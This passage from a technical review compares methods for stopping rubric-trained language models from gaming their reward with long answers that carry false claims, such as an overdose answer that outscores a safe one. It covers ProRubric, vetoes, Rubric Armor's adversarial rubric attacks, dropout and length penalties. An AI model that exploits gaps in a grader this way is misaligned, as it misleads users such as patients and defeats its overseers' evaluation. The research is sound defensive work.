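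ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points that ordinary rubric training loses, and it also raises coverage. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum and 62.5 for the untrained model. At both model sizes, patients would still get less appropriate answers than before training.

Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by an average of only 2.3 points across three seeds (4.0, 2.1 and 0.9). The removal was incomplete because it deleted only sentences that matched explicit failure phrases. Even so, most of the benefit seems to come from the grouping, which acts only on what the criteria already cover, rather than from the clauses, which could catch unlisted errors.

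The last row of the table, which combines ProRubric with the drift penalty, is the most promising. The model reached 48.0, compared with 27.9 with the same penalty and the weighted sum. It also kept a coverage gain of about 4 points and wrote answers about half as long as those from ProRubric alone.

On the MedQA exam, a rough proxy for accuracy, the ProRubric model scored 65.1, about the same as the untrained model (65.2) and better than the ordinary one (62.6). Answers of 9,800 characters probably still contain many more errors than answers of 3,000, because the reward adds the groups together and the model can earn points by covering more of them.

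ProRubric takes little compute to apply. It needs one generation per prompt before training, and the grader then returns a handful of verdicts instead of 20 or 30. The automatic checks on the new rubrics only confirm that every criterion appears once and that the weights are positive, so a false statement in a rewritten paragraph would pass them and affect the reward.

### A veto on the whole answer

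A stricter design lets one condition set the entire reward to zero. With a veto on dangerous doses, the overdose answer scores 0 and the safe answer that omits the warning signs scores 0.73. In the worked examples for ordinary coverage, a general correctness criterion, FORK and failure clauses, the overdose answer scores higher than the safe one, which gets 0.41 with failure clauses. The veto ranks the two answers correctly, since the overdose could destroy a child's liver.

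The same severity can make a broad veto useless. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are false and any false claim triggers the veto. With 12 claims per answer, about 72% of answers score zero, but a group of 16 answers will nearly always include one with no false claims. With 33 claims per answer, about 97% score zero. All 16 answers in a group then fail about 60% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those prompts. These figures assume that the answers err independently, but answers to the same hard question tend to share mistakes, so groups where every answer fails would be even more common in practice.

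A veto also magnifies the grader's mistakes, since one false alarm cancels the reward for an otherwise excellent answer. It is best kept for a few errors that could injure someone and that a program or a knowledgeable grader can recognize reliably, such as a dose above an expert-supplied limit. FORK could penalize ordinary false sentences, while the veto would impose a much larger penalty for the dangerous ones.

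### Finding the missing criteria

Someone can add a missing criterion to a rubric once an answer has shown the gap. OnlineRubrics, a method that Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this during training. At every step, a model compares an answer from the model in training with one from a control model and writes additional criteria based on the differences. If only the model in training has started to invent trials, the new criteria could include one against invented trials, which would lower the reward for such answers from that step on.

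In the comparison by Ryu and colleagues, which used the base model as the control, the effect was small. Factual correctness rose from 3.77 under ordinary coverage to 4.05, still well below the base model's 4.90. Recall was higher than under any other reward, and answers stayed long. One likely reason is that a comparison also finds useful content that an answer lacks, so the method adds criteria for what to include as well as what to avoid. The new criteria are also yes-or-no items, so the cap described above applies to them.

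Ryu and colleagues also tried lists of errors inside FORK. For each prompt, a model compared a base-model answer with one from a model that had already gone through ordinary rubric training, and wrote criteria against the faults it found. The grader applied these criteria to every sentence in place of the two general questions about necessity and truth. The win rate was 20.7% with these prepared lists and 14.3% when the model rewrote the criteria at every training step, compared with 44.0% for the general questions. Under a different judge's prompt, the prepared lists did slightly better than the general questions on RubricHub (88.6% against 84.6%) but worse on HealthBench (80.3% against 87.3%). The lists rewritten at every step did worst under both prompts.

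Another option is to look for gaps in the rubric before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to attack a rubric and another to repair it. The attacker writes a bad answer that should still get full marks, and names the defect. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. The repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops earlier if three in a row bring no change.

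Their example is a question about the capital of France. The answer correctly says Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, and the repaired one adds the missing fact. With the fever rubric, an attacker might well produce the overdose answer, and the repair would add a maximum dose.

The method improved the rubrics on a test of whether the better of two answers gets the higher score. Over nine sets of such pairs, accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. Yang and colleagues then used the resulting rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 chat prompts, and these models had the best result on 13 of 15 measures.

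This is good evidence for better rubrics but weak evidence about unlisted errors. The chat benchmarks measure overall preference, with GPT-4.1 as judge, and nobody counted false claims. The repairs also added few criteria. In one test suite, the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric. A repair closes one gap, and it closes others only if the new wording happens to be general. If the repaired rubric mentions only the continent, for example, an answer that puts Paris on the Danube still gets full marks. The attacker is also a different model from the one in training, so it may never produce the mistakes that a 7-billion-parameter model makes halfway through a run.

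This method makes all its extra model calls before training. Each round takes up to six steps, so seven rounds need about 40 calls per prompt if each step takes one call. For the 12,519 medical prompts in RubricHub, that would be about half a million calls, considerably fewer than FORK needs. Yang and colleagues list the repeated calls as a limitation, along with the risk that an error by the quality judge ends up in the rubric.

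### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at every training step, usually 30 to 50%, and always keeps at least three. The same reduced list applies to all answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. The aim is to keep a model from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion may be missing at the next step.

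After long training with half of the criteria hidden, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 30.1% on HealthBench's hard subset under a stronger judge, compared with 28.2% when none were hidden. On ResearchQA it scored 57.4%, compared with 50.4%. The training grader also credited fewer criteria that the stronger judge rejected. Hiding similarly worded criteria together worked better still, because otherwise a near-copy of the hidden criterion keeps rewarding the same trick.

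An unlisted error costs nothing under this scheme. Let δ be the difference between an answer's mark on a criterion and the group's average mark. The answer's score relative to its group, before the final rescaling, is the sum of *w*δ over the criteria that remain, and dropout changes its average only by a constant factor:

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k$$

where *f* is the share of hidden criteria. The overdose answer and the sound answer have the same mark on every criterion, so they have the same score for every possible selection. Taking items off the list can't introduce a difference that the full list lacks.

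Dropout could have an indirect benefit. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. The models with dropout wrote more varied text. Fewer empty templates might mean fewer false claims, or they might leave more room for specific claims that are false. Both judges in the study graded against rubrics, so its results don't show which happened. However, the method changes only one line in the reward function and adds no calls to the grader.

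### Length penalties

False claims in rubric training seem to grow roughly in line with length, so making answers shorter is an obvious remedy. With a penalty of λ for each claim, the expected gain from adding one more claim becomes

$$\Delta r = p\,\frac{w}{W} - \lambda$$

where *p* is the chance that it meets a new criterion and *w*/*W* is that criterion's share of the total weight. In the earlier example with 26 criteria and a 5% chance, each claim was worth 0.19 points out of 100, so a penalty of 0.2 points would stop the model from adding them. The probability that the claim is false appears nowhere in the formula. A true and a false claim with the same chance of meeting a criterion are equally likely to survive, so the penalty lowers the number of false claims and leaves their share alone.

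Limiting length also removes useful material. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the response limit shortened the text by 42% and lowered coverage by 1.7 points. The study's penalty on very long answers probably did little, because most answers were too short to trigger it. A penalty has to start at a length the model reaches, and the right length is different for a question about a feverish baby than for a literature review.

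Good and bad rewards also differ in more than answer length. When the researchers limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the ProRubric model's answer over the ordinary model's in 83% of the decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science. FORK works like a length penalty but penalizes only sentences that are wrong or add nothing, so a long answer can still score well when the question needs one. A plain length penalty makes sense mainly when five grader calls per answer are not feasible.

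### The approaches side by side

The costs in this table are only roughly comparable, and the studies tested their rewards in different ways. Only Ryu and colleagues rated factual correctness, and only for some of the rewards.

| Approach | Unlisted errors that cost something | What it misses | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORK | False or unsafe claims in sentences that earn credit; other false claims as padding | Errors the grader believes; severity | At least five calls per answer; slightly lower recall |
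| Preference over the base model's answer | Any error the grader notices and weighs | Which sentence was wrong | Much lower recall |
| General correctness criterion | The first error the grader notices | Every further error | Almost nothing |
| Groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | Faults that a clause happens to cover | False claims outside the clauses; surplus length | One rewrite per prompt |
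| Veto on the whole answer | The few errors it names, at full price | Everything else | Lost signal when all answers fail; costly false alarms |
| Criteria added in training (OnlineRubrics) | Errors that a comparison brings to light | Errors that both answers share | A comparison and new criteria at every step |
| Repair before training (RubricArmor) | Errors the attacker thinks of | Mistakes peculiar to the model in training | About 40 calls per prompt, once |
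| Rubric Dropout | None | All of them | No extra calls |
| Length penalty | None directly; fewer claims of every kind | The difference between true and false | Lost coverage |
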